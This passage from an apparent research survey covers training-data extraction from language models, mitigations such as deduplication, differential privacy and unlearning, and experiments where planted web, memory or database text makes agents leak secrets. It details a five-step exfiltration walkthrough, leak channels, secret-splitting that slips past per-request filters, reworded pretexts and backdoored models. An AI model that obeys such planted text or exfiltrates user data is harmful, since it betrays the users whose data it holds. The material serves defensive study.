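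Size had a large effect. Among Pythia models, which differ only in size, the blank headers drew out 6 verified addresses from the model with 160 million parameters and 263 from the one with 1.4 billion. Repetition mattered just as much. The next table combines all 63 runs, which covered seven models, three styles of prompt and 315,000 outputs:

| Copies in the training data | Addresses | Recovered at least once | Share |
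|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 3 | 0.2% |
| 2–3 | 23,173 | 76 | 0.3% |
| 4–5 | 15,864 | 49 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 189 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 335 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 1,191 | 26.9% |

The extraction rate hardly changes up to 13 copies, then rises steeply. An address typically reaches 50 copies because it is in an email signature, which every message and quoted reply repeats. Phone numbers show the same pattern, although the rate for numbers seen once was higher than for addresses, at 8 of 564 (1.4%). Phone numbers within one company often share their leading digits, so lucky guesses may explain some of the difference.

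### Near misses, translations and redacted copies

All these tests count only exact matches, so they leave out near misses. In Chen and Shokri's results for Pythia-6.9b, 10.5% of ten-token endings were fully correct and another 18.7% had only one or two wrong tokens, so near misses were nearly twice as common as exact matches. Their broader figure, which classes 90% of sequences as partially memorised, is less informative because it includes some that the model got almost entirely wrong. The rate of exact matches also varied widely by kind of text, and was above 40% for sequences from the code-sharing site GitHub.

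Their method for recovering near misses, membership decoding, compares the target model with a small reference model that has memorised less. At each position it takes the 20 most probable tokens and picks the one with the highest score,

score = P / (0.75 × R + 0.25),

where P is the target model's probability for the token and R is the reference model's. Suppose both models give a common word a probability of 0.5, while the true next token gets 0.4 from the target and 0.02 from the reference. The common word scores 0.8 and the true token about 1.5, so the method picks the true token where ordinary greedy decoding would have picked the common word. A reference model with 70 million parameters was enough to help against one with 12 billion. An attacker needs access to token probabilities, which some commercial services provide for the top 20 tokens.

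An attacker may be able to extract training data with prompts in a different language from the original text. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took English web passages that led up to an email address, phone number or Twitter handle, and translated them into French, Italian, Spanish and German. GPT-J, trained mainly on English, reproduced 726 of 4,695 email addresses when given the English passages and between 108 and 121 when given each set of translations. Qwen2.5 7B, a multilingual model from Alibaba, reproduced 328 from the English passages and between 193 and 227 from each set of translations. The researchers searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies, so the models had probably never seen them.

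Wording mattered more than language. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the passages in English, the models reproduced about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and handles as they did with the original wording. Paraphrasing in another language cut the number to about a tenth. Someone who knows only the gist of a private message would therefore extract far fewer of these details than someone who has its text. For Qwen and Meta's Llama models, nobody outside the companies has confirmed that the training data included these passages, so some of these models' correct answers may be guesses based on names in the prompt.

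A redacted copy of a document can supply the exact wording around the removed details. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied models that can fill in blanks anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. They fine-tuned two such models on 10,000 Enron emails. When given the emails with the personal details blanked out, the models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many details as they did from the preceding text alone. One of them, LLaDA-8B, recovered 40.5% of the email addresses. The setting is plausible, since courts and regulators release documents in this form. But the researchers trained the models on each email five times to make sure there was memorisation to measure, and a model trained on each email once would probably memorise less.

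### From a famous book to a private fact

Experiments with books show that a commercial chatbot can reproduce long stretches of its training data despite its safeguards. This matters if a provider later trains on what users type or what their agents fetch, but books are close to a worst case. The web is full of copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*, and Ahmed and colleagues mostly picked books that another model had already memorised. Even so, most of their attempts recovered a tenth of the book or less. A fact that occurs once in the training data is much harder to extract. In the Enron table, the rate is about 1 in 600, including any lucky guesses.

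That rate could be higher in today's commercial models, because they are far larger than the seven in the Enron experiment and larger models memorise more. But they also train on far more text, and memorisation of a given passage weakens as the rest of the training data grows. *Hubble* (2025) calls this effect dilution and studied it by training matched models on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. These experiments don't show how the two effects balance in a current model.

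The measures used for books also cannot detect a short secret. Near-verbatim recall counts only passages of at least 100 words, so a model could recite every bank reference it had seen and still score zero. The difficulty of checking the output gives some protection against attackers. A researcher can compare a recited chapter with the printed book, but a thief who gets thousands of plausible reference numbers has to find out which are real and who they belong to. More than nine in ten of the address-like strings that GPT-J produced failed verification.

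Text that a user types once may appear many times in the training data. If a developer turns every exchange into a separate training example that includes the conversation so far, a reference number from the first message will appear in all of them. *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026) reports attacks on bots that handle tasks such as bookings. The attacks extracted hundreds to thousands of dialogue states, which are structured records of what a user has asked for, and repetition of text from turn to turn increased memorisation. An agent that reopens the same file at several steps of a task could duplicate the file's text in the same way.

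Training the model only to produce the assistant's answers would not necessarily protect what the user wrote. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) finds that models can memorise personal data that appears only in their input, even though they are never trained to output it. A small, specialised dataset may reduce the effect but does not remove it. Web pages and files that an agent fetches are inputs of this kind.

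None of these experiments tested whether someone could recover conversations that a company had collected from its users, so they offer only indirect evidence about that case. They suggest that details that recur are the most exposed, such as the address in a signature or the account number in a template that someone pastes into every request. A public page that an agent fetches may add little new risk, because the model's developer could have collected it from the web anyway. A stranger looks unlikely to extract the bank reference, which was typed once and never quoted back, but the risk grows with every extra copy of the conversation that the software makes.

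## Experiments on preventing and removing memorisation

Since extra copies make a text easier to extract, a developer can start by deleting them before training. The developer can then filter out personal data, limit what the model learns from any one text, block memorised text as the model produces it, or try to remove it from the weights after training.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication deletes repeated text from a dataset. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito et al., 2021) introduced one tool that finds repeated passages of at least 50 tokens and another that finds nearly identical documents. One popular dataset contained a single 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times. Models trained on the deduplicated data emitted memorised text about ten times less often. They also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, so deduplication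 has almost no drawbacks apart from the computation it requires.

The Enron results give a rough idea of how much deduplication would protect personal data. Makhlouf and colleagues found that the 20% of addresses with 14 or more copies accounted for 83% of the addresses recovered. If every address had leaked at the rate of those that occurred once, their 63 runs would have recovered about 144 addresses instead of 1,843, and about 390 phone numbers instead of 1,091. The estimate for addresses is shaky because it depends on only three recoveries. The experiment also didn't include a model trained on deduplicated data.

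Deduplication that searches for long repeated passages can miss short secrets. An email address in a signature is far shorter than 50 tokens, and the text around it changes from message to message, so most copies may remain. Searching for much shorter repeats would delete ordinary phrases. Deduplication also keeps one copy of each passage, and Morris and colleagues found that a model trained on deduplicated text still memorised some of the rarest passages.

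### Filtering personal data

A filter looks for personal details and deletes them or replaces them with placeholders. Developers mostly search training sets for character patterns, because model-based detectors are too slow at that scale. Subramani and colleagues improved the patterns and checked a sample of the results by hand. They estimate that 77% of the email addresses their detector flagged in the Pile were genuine, but only 22% of the phone numbers. Deleting every flagged phone number would remove about a million harmless strings. One such string is 2147483647, the largest value of a common integer type, which looks like a Dallas phone number.

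The check measured false alarms but not how many genuine details the detectors missed. A bank reference may have no standard format, in which case no general pattern would find it. Subramani and colleagues recommend aggressive filtering but did not train a model on filtered data to see how much it helps.

Filtering out one person's data can also expose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) inserted Enron email addresses into Wikipedia text, each exactly once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the result. They sent the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced. They then deleted those addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original model again and repeated the prompts. The model no longer produced the deleted addresses, but it produced others that it had not produced before. The same prompts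 stopped yielding addresses only after four rounds.

Chance differences between training runs do not explain this, because when Borkar and colleagues trained five fresh models on the unchanged data, these revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. Removing a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. The first model had already given the newly exposed addresses a relatively high probability, so they were probably close to being extractable from the start.

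Adding some people's addresses to the training data also made other people's easier to extract. Borkar and colleagues trained ten models on growing shares of the addresses and extracted 57 from the model trained on half of them, but 283 from the one trained on all. Addresses present in every dataset became up to about 7.5 times easier to extract. A filter that removes most personal data should therefore also protect the people it misses, while deleting a few people's data on request may expose others. The experiments used small fine-tuning datasets, and it is unclear how large either effect would be in a full training run.

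### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Deduplication and filtering work only if software can recognise the risky text. Differential privacy avoids that problem by limiting how much any one record can change what a trained model does. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following definition. A randomised training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

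Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

S can stand for any result an attacker wants, such as a model that completes the bank reference correctly. ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely the record can make that result. δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Smaller values of ε and δ mean stronger protection.

At ε = 2, the factor is e², or about 7.4. Suppose the reference consists of ten random digits and occurs in one record. An attacker using a model trained without that record has one chance in ten billion of guessing the reference in one try. If the training data includes the record and δ is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, the chance is at most about 8.5 in ten billion. The same factor gives less protection against membership inference. An attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training data could become up to 88% certain, because the odds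 can rise to 7.4 to 1. At ε = 16, which some of the experiments below use, the factor is about 8.9 million.

The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), takes a batch of examples and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each weight to fit them better. Abadi and colleagues' version, DP-SGD, does this at each step:

1. The software picks each of the N training examples at random with probability L/N, which gives a batch of about L examples.
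2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example and clips it to g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is a fixed limit. If C is 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1, and one of length 0.5 stays the same.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum, and divides by L.
4. It adjusts the weights according to this noisy average.
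5. It adds the step's privacy cost to a running total, from which it calculates ε for the chosen δ.

Clipping prevents any single example from shifting the sum of the gradients by more than C, and the noise is large enough to obscure a shift of that size. The model can still learn a pattern that thousands of examples share, because their gradients add up and outweigh the noise, but it mostly doesn't learn a reference number that occurs once.

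The ε that can be proven for a training run depends partly on the quality of the accounting method. For the same run of 10,000 steps, with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Abadi and colleagues' method gives an ε of about 1.26, while the best earlier method gives 9.34.

### What counts as one record

The guarantee covers only a specified record, called the unit of protection. Google trained VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, from scratch with DP-SGD, giving it an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain it, the model can generally supply it.

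The guarantee applies to individual sequences rather than whole documents. According to the technical report, also titled *VaultGemma* (2025), the software split long documents across sequences and packed short ones together. It could also sample one document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate unit under the guarantee. By the simplest rule, k copies multiply ε by k, so seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14, and the factor e^ε grows from 7.4 to about 1.2 million.

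Per-record protection is also weaker for people who write more. In *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) count a median of 2 emails per sender in their Enron training data, but a maximum of 5,049. They tested two methods of user-level protection, in which D and D′ differ by everything one person contributed. One caps the number of records per person and adds enough noise to cover them all. The other averages the gradients from each person's records and clips that average. With a cap of ten emails per sender, the first method raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 19.5 without privacy protection to 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1.

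Protecting everything a person wrote does not protect what others wrote about them. Chua and colleagues' experiment protected data by sender, so an email from a bank would count as the bank's data and not the customer's. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues more generally that secrets in language have no clear boundaries, so withholding any one unit of data cannot guarantee privacy. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) adds that protecting whole conversations would require a prohibitive amount of noise, while protecting single words leaves the context from which an attacker can infer the secret.

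Despite these objections, the guarantee does cover a secret that occurs once, in one record. But a vendor's ε means little unless the vendor also states the unit it applies to. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) states that its guarantee covers one prompt and weakens for a person who contributes several. NIST, the US standards agency, has published guidelines to help organisations assess such claims.

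### VaultGemma and the loss in capability

Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples. It detected no memorised continuations, even when it allowed up to 10% of the text to differ. Every Gemma model trained without differential privacy showed detectable memorisation. The mathematical limit that differential privacy places on memorisation is stronger evidence than this test, which used one prompt per sample, if a text appears in only one training sequence. The limit is weak for text repeated across many sequences, so the test matters more there.

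The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (simple science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
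| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says the result is comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had different training data, so differential privacy may not explain the whole gap. The largest relative loss is on TriviaQA, as one would expect from a method that suppresses rare facts.

A model trained this way may also state falsehoods in place of the facts it failed to learn. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and measured the share of claims that the real article supported. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, against 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which had the same training mixture as VaultGemma but about twice the parameters. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although OpenAI released it before any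 of those articles existed.

Ramesh and colleagues also trained the original GPT-2 on invented facts to see how often a fact must recur before a model learns it. Without noise, one appearance in each of 15 passes over the data was enough. At ε = 30 the model needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it did not learn a fact even with 60. The dataset was tiny, which makes the noise unusually damaging, so these thresholds probably do not apply to a model like VaultGemma.

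Developers could instead apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune a model, but that leaves the data from its earlier training unprotected. It can also make the model less accurate and slow down training. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) used DP-SGD to train a model with 3 billion parameters on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Even at ε = 16, the model picked the preferred answer only 55% of the time, compared with 64% after ordinary training and 50% for guessing. Training with DP-SGD took six times as long as ordinary training.

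Part of the extra memory and computation comes from clipping, which needs a separate gradient length for every example. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, reduced both by estimating those lengths, and matched the usual accuracy when fine-tuning a model with a billion parameters. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the research behind VaultGemma, supports using much smaller models and much larger batches than usual, because noise matters less in larger batches. VaultGemma's batches held about 518,000 sequences. Its co-developer Amer Sinha still used it as the example of differential privacy at production scale in a June 2026 conference talk, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*.

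Another option is to train a generator with differential privacy and use its synthetic text in place of the real data. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that synthetic data is not private by itself, because a generator trained without differential privacy can copy its training records.

### Blocking memorised text in the output

An output filter compares text with an index of the training data as the model generates it, and stops or changes the answer when too long a run of tokens matches. The developer must build and store that index. Because the filter doesn't change the weights, it is useless once someone has a copy of them and can run the model without it.

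*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that blocked every exact match to training text above a set length. The filter worked as designed, but the model still leaked training text with small changes, for example when a prompt asked for it in a different style. Ahmed and colleagues also got past output filters when they extracted books.

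Short secrets are also hard to filter. A filter that looks for runs of 50 tokens will miss a ten-digit reference number, and one that looks for very short runs will block ordinary sentences. A visible refusal may even help an attacker, because it suggests that the blocked text was in the training data.

### Unlearning

Someone may ask for data to be deleted after a model has trained on it, but deleting a stored chat does not change the model. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The exact and most reliable method is to remove the data and train again, as Borkar and colleagues did with their addresses, but doing this for every request would be too expensive for a large model. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing weights, for example by training the model to give the unwanted text a low probability.

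Tests have repeatedly recovered knowledge that approximate unlearning methods were supposed to remove. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, took models after unlearning, fine-tuned them on some of the removed facts, and tested them on other removed facts that could not be inferred from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, so much of the information must still have been in the weights.

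Supposedly forgotten knowledge can also return without an attacker. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took models that had undergone unlearning and rounded their weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding undid much of it. Newer methods may do better, but a developer would have to test for recovery both with and without an attacker.

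Ordinary forgetting is just as unreliable. Borkar and colleagues saw addresses disappear from a model's output during training and return after it trained on text that shared fragments with them, such as a first name. In *Sleeping Secrets*, fine-tuning a model on its own guesses had a similar effect.

### Why queries cannot confirm deletion

If an outsider asks a model for a deleted text and does not get it, the weights may still encode the text. Another prompt or another try might produce it, or an output filter could be blocking it. The outsider cannot round the weights to check, and can fine-tune the model only if the vendor offers that as a service. Even then, failing to recover the text would not show that it is gone.

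A successful extraction is not conclusive either. The vendor may have deleted one copy while another remained on a public web page, or the model may have guessed the text from a pattern. As with membership inference, telling these cases apart would require a second model trained without the text, which only the vendor could train.

Even someone with full access to the weights could not prove deletion from them alone. Deletion is a claim about how the vendor produced the weights, and different datasets can in principle lead to the same weights. The evidence therefore has to come partly from records of the training data and the training run. A person who planted a random training canary in advance has a better chance of showing that the model learned from their data, but a low rank for the canary would not prove deletion.

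## Experiments in which web pages make agents leak data

Methods that limit memorisation do not protect a bank reference in an agent's context window. Researchers have planted hostile instructions in web pages, files and databases that agents read, to measure how often the agents leak such data.

### From a web page to an outgoing request

Suppose the person with the connected mailbox asks their assistant to summarise a page that a thief has prepared. The theft takes five steps.

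1. The thief publishes an ordinary-looking article and adds an instruction that human visitors can't see, for example in white letters on a white background.
2. The assistant's software fetches the page and puts its text, including the hidden part, into the context window.
3. The model follows the planted instruction as if it were part of the task. It requests a mailbox search for the bank's message, and the software adds the message to the window.
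4. The model asks to open one more web address. The address belongs to the thief's server and has the bank reference appended to it.
5. The software opens the address, and the thief's server logs it like any other visit. The assistant then gives the person the summary they asked for.

If the bank's message is already in the context window, the thief doesn't need step 3. The user allows the assistant to make every kind of tool call in the sequence. Security researchers call such an assistant a confused deputy, because an outsider tricks it into misusing its legitimate powers.

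*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* includes the server log of an attack in which web pages made ChatGPT leak a made-up birthday, which stood in for private data. Within five seconds, ChatGPT's browsing tool requested a blog page prepared for the attack, a second page with text designed to overcome the model's safety training, and a third address that contained the birthday in place of a page number.

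### The ways out

Opening a link is only one of the channels through which data can leave.

| Channel | How the reference leaves | What the thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| Opened link | The agent opens an address that contains it | A web server |
| Loaded image | The model's answer includes an image whose address contains it, and the chat interface loads the image | A web server |
| Search query | The agent includes it in a search | Control of the search service or of a source that the service contacts |
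| Web form | The agent types it into a form and submits it | A website |
| Message | The agent sends it by email or chat | An account that can receive it |
| Shared file or database | The agent writes it where other people can read it | Permission to read that place |

The image channel requires no tool call, because the interface fetches the picture while displaying the answer. For the other channels, leakage depends largely on whether the software asks the user first. *Takedown* (2025) found that one of the coding agents it examined opened web addresses without asking. A planted instruction could therefore make that agent send out anything in its context, including the user's open files. In *Mind the Web* (2025), a browser agent asked only for a summary opened a system file on the user's computer and submitted its contents through a form on the attacker's website.

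### Instructions in link previews

Some assistants automatically fetch the title and description of any link in a conversation, so a planted instruction can reach the model even if the user never asked it to read the page. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model. The researchers put a made-up secret in the agent's context window and asked it to summarise a page that had an instruction planted in its title, description, body or link text.

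The agent sent a request to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs (88%) with planted text and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages, so the planted text must have been the cause. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so a person or filter that checked only the answers would have missed them.

In half of the runs, the page told the agent to split the secret into four pieces and send each in a separate request. The first request contained sensitive data in 26.3% of these runs, compared with 96.7% of the ordinary ones, so a filter that inspects one request at a time would catch less. Part of the drop comes from failed attacks, since at least one request reached the attacker in 99% of the ordinary runs but only 77% of the split ones. Lan and colleagues don't report how often all four pieces arrived.

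By definition, the measure cannot fall as more requests are counted, but for split secrets it falls to 15.8% when the first three are counted. The 73% figure is therefore best read as a rough indication.

The set-up favoured the attacker because the secret was already in the context window and the agent had no security instructions. Lan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their results may understate the risk from larger models, which follow instructions more reliably.

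### Differences between models

A comparison of more than two dozen models gives that suggestion little support. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025) built an agent with a web tool and a company knowledge base that contained a project secret. When a user asked for a summary of a blog post, hidden text in the post told the agent to look up the secret, as in the bank example, and then send it to the researchers' server. They tested each model with 1,068 attacks, made from 89 templates in 12 versions each.

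xAI's Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of the attacks, Alibaba's Qwen3 235B in 28.3% and Claude 3 Haiku in 6.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 nano never leaked it. Size had no clear effect. The version of the open model Hermes 4 with 70 billion parameters leaked in 6.0% of attacks, and the version with 405 billion in 0.1%. Rall and colleagues think that training matters more, and point out that OpenAI trains its models to give instructions from tools a lower priority than those from developers and users.

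Undisguised attack templates worked best, succeeding in just over 12% of cases across all models, and most attempts to encode or rewrite them lowered the success rate. Some of the templates that still worked had been public since 2023. Rall and colleagues tried each attack only once, so a persistent attacker might succeed more often. They also used no safeguards outside the model, so attacks on a well-defended product might succeed less often.

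### Differences in wording

A model that ignores a blunt demand for a secret may comply when the web page gives a different pretext. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave agents a made-up session token and told them never to reveal it or send it anywhere except one trusted address. Each agent then had to summarise a page, and could either finish or post data to an address. The posting tool only recorded the request, so nothing left the machine. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the token after reading the poisoned page but not after reading a clean version.

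OpenAI's GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials with ten openly worded kinds of attack. Rahman and Kim then reworded the attacks, keeping the goal but changing the pretext. Some pages said a routine technical step required the token, for example as a signature or a configuration value. Others gave an address that resembled the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the token in all 20 trials with each of the two strongest rewordings, and in 40% of trials on average across the whole set. Four of the other five models also leaked far more often after the rewording, with Google's Gemma 2 9B rising from 22% to 86%. Mistral 7B barely changed, going from 26% to 27.5%.

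These rates depend heavily on the exact wording. On GPT-4o, five paraphrases of the signature pretext succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker needs only one that works, and Rahman and Kim calculate that trying three of these paraphrases would succeed about 96% of the time. Inventing a new pretext was much harder, and thirteen new ones failed in all 130 trials. But when the researchers put four of those failed ideas into a page that already worked, the agent leaked in 10 of 40 trials, so other attackers could adapt a single effective page.

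The instruction to protect the token made little difference. GPT-4o leaked the token on 32% of the reworded trials with that instruction and 38% without it, a gap that could be due to chance. Rahman and Kim conclude that the model didn't recognise the reworded step as disclosure. When the page called the token a credential, the model became cautious and leaked nothing. A bank reference might not trigger the same caution, since a page could call it an invoice number.

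Wording had a similarly large effect on a commercial chatbot in *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection*. An older trick, pretending that the user's task was already complete, got ChatGPT to follow a planted instruction in 4 of 136 attempts. A new one, presenting the user's request and the start of the page as just an example, worked in 121 of 168. An attempt counted as a success if ChatGPT followed the planted instruction, whatever it was. The researchers demonstrated the theft of the birthday separately and gave no success rate for it. They also tested only in Korean and assumed that the attacker could guess the user's request in advance.

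Rahman and Kim got no leaks from ChatGPT in 48 trials, although some of the same pages had worked every time on GPT-4o through OpenAI's service for developers. They could not tell whether the product used a different model, a filter or stricter instructions. Their test counted a leak only if the token appeared in the chatbot's reply, whereas the birthday leaked through a web request, with the help of an extra page aimed at the safety training. The 48 failures are evidence that those pages don't work through that channel, but they don't establish that the product was safe.

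### Teams of agents

Companies often divide work among several agents, one of which, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to the others. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planted instruction can spread through such a team. One agent searched an employee database and another sent emails. The database agent could read a private table of US social security numbers only when acting for a user with special rights.

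The attacker had no right to read the numbers, but planted an instruction in a text field of the public table. Later, a user who did have that right asked a harmless question, such as which department somebody worked in. The database agent read the planted text, retrieved the numbers and instructed the orchestrator to send them to the attacker, which it did through the email agent. The access control worked as designed, but did not prevent the leak because the request came from a user entitled to the data.

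Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models and counted a theft only when the right numbers reached the right address. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1 mini leaked once in every 7 to 9 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 14 to 20 and GPT-4.1 once in 34 to 56, depending on the size of the database. OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 never leaked. Even at a rate of one leak per 500 questions, a company whose 100 employees each ask one question a day can expect a leak about every five days.

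Claude Sonnet 4's resistance depended on its role in the team of agents and on the route by which data could leak. When Claude was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents, the attacker needed only 6 to 16 questions on average to steal data. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, which removed signs that might have helped Claude recognize the attack. In a version without the email agent, the attacker instead asked for the private numbers to be put in the public table, and Claude copied them there about once every 78 to 500 questions.

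### Instructions that wait in memory

Long-term memory can hold private facts worth stealing, and it can also carry a planted instruction from one session to the next. Suppose a web page gets the assistant to save a note about how to handle messages from the bank, phrased as the user's own preference. Nothing leaks in that session. Weeks later, the user asks about their account, the software adds the note to the context window, and the model follows it and sends out the account reference.

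The delay makes the attack harder to prevent and trace. The assistant may read the web page in a session without mailbox access, then read the mail in a later session with no web page open. Checking each session separately for Willison's three conditions could therefore miss that the assistant meets all of them across sessions.

*Bad Memory* (2026) tested instructions planted in the files that agents use as memory. One attack tried to steal credentials through the files of standing instructions that coding agents load when they start. Others tried to cause unauthorised tool use or targeted a brand. Some models resisted an attack without removing the hostile instruction from their memory. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised a planted rule about a brand and refused to follow it, but left it for the user to delete, so the rule remained for later sessions. GPT-5.2 never made the unauthorised tool call,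 but it didn't identify the planted text as malicious and moved it to another file.

An attacker can also steal data without planting text, by distributing a compromised model. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) demonstrated this with models trained to respond to certain ordinary words by retrieving stored user data and sending it out disguised as a search.

### How far the results carry over

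The experiments are simpler than a real theft. They use made-up secrets, which models may leak more or less often than real personal data. Mock tools keep the experiments safe but leave out obstacles such as confirmation prompts and network filters. Lan and colleagues, like Rahman and Kim, put the secret in the context window, so their agents never had to find it. All the rates apply only when the agent reads hostile text, so an estimate of everyday risk would also need to include how often that happens.

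The age of the models matters even more. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, found that the attack success rates of 42–98% in recent papers mostly come from retired models and from the weakest model in each comparison. When Saban rebuilt the published techniques as handwritten templates, they failed in all 140 multi-step browser attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a result compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. But when the same two models worked as coding agents, instructions planted in skills (add-on guides that the agents load) succeeded up to 100% of the time. The models' resistance seems specific to browsing, where attacks have received the most attention.

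Later models are not always safer. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models and judged an average of 19.6% of the attacked runs compromised. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 12.6%, lower than the 26.3% for GPT-5 but higher than the 8.4% for the older and smaller GPT-5 Nano.

Tests with fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is, because developers can train against those attacks and real attackers can change theirs. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared a fixed attack with attacks that aim for a wrong result close to what the user wanted. The figures are the percentages of attacks that succeeded in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks.

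| Model | Fixed attack, one try | Near-target attack, one try | Near-target attack, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5 | 6.2 | 16.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 13.7 | 32.4 |

The four models look almost equally safe on the fixed attack but differ by a factor of four on the other. These near-target attacks corrupt the agent's work and don't steal data, so the figures are not leak rates. Automated attackers that learn from their failures can also expose differences between models. One such system, described in *Agent Against Agent* (2026), hijacked Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 28.6% of first attempts, where human attackers had averaged 1.0%. It succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8% of cases, even with ten attempts.

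Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, include results against adaptive attackers, which change their approach as they go. According to VentureBeat, in the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt against an agent that operates a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one attack succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

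The figures improved quickly after that. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes prompt injection as the area of agent safety with the largest gains. According to The Decoder's report on the card, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. By Saban's method, zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3%. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

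Most of these scores combine data theft with other kinds of hijacking. Where researchers report theft separately, newer models often resist it better. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) planted instructions in synthetic documents and found that attempts to extract data succeeded 2% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and 40% on GPT-4o.

A model that resists most attacks can still leak secrets often. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), language models attacked other models over several turns. Overall, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.6 (7.9%), compared with 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The order reversed when the task was to protect a secret from the current session. In a repeat of that test, Opus leaked the secret in 30 of 60 contests, GPT-5.4 in 6 and Gemini in 3.

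## Experiments on stopping agents from leaking data

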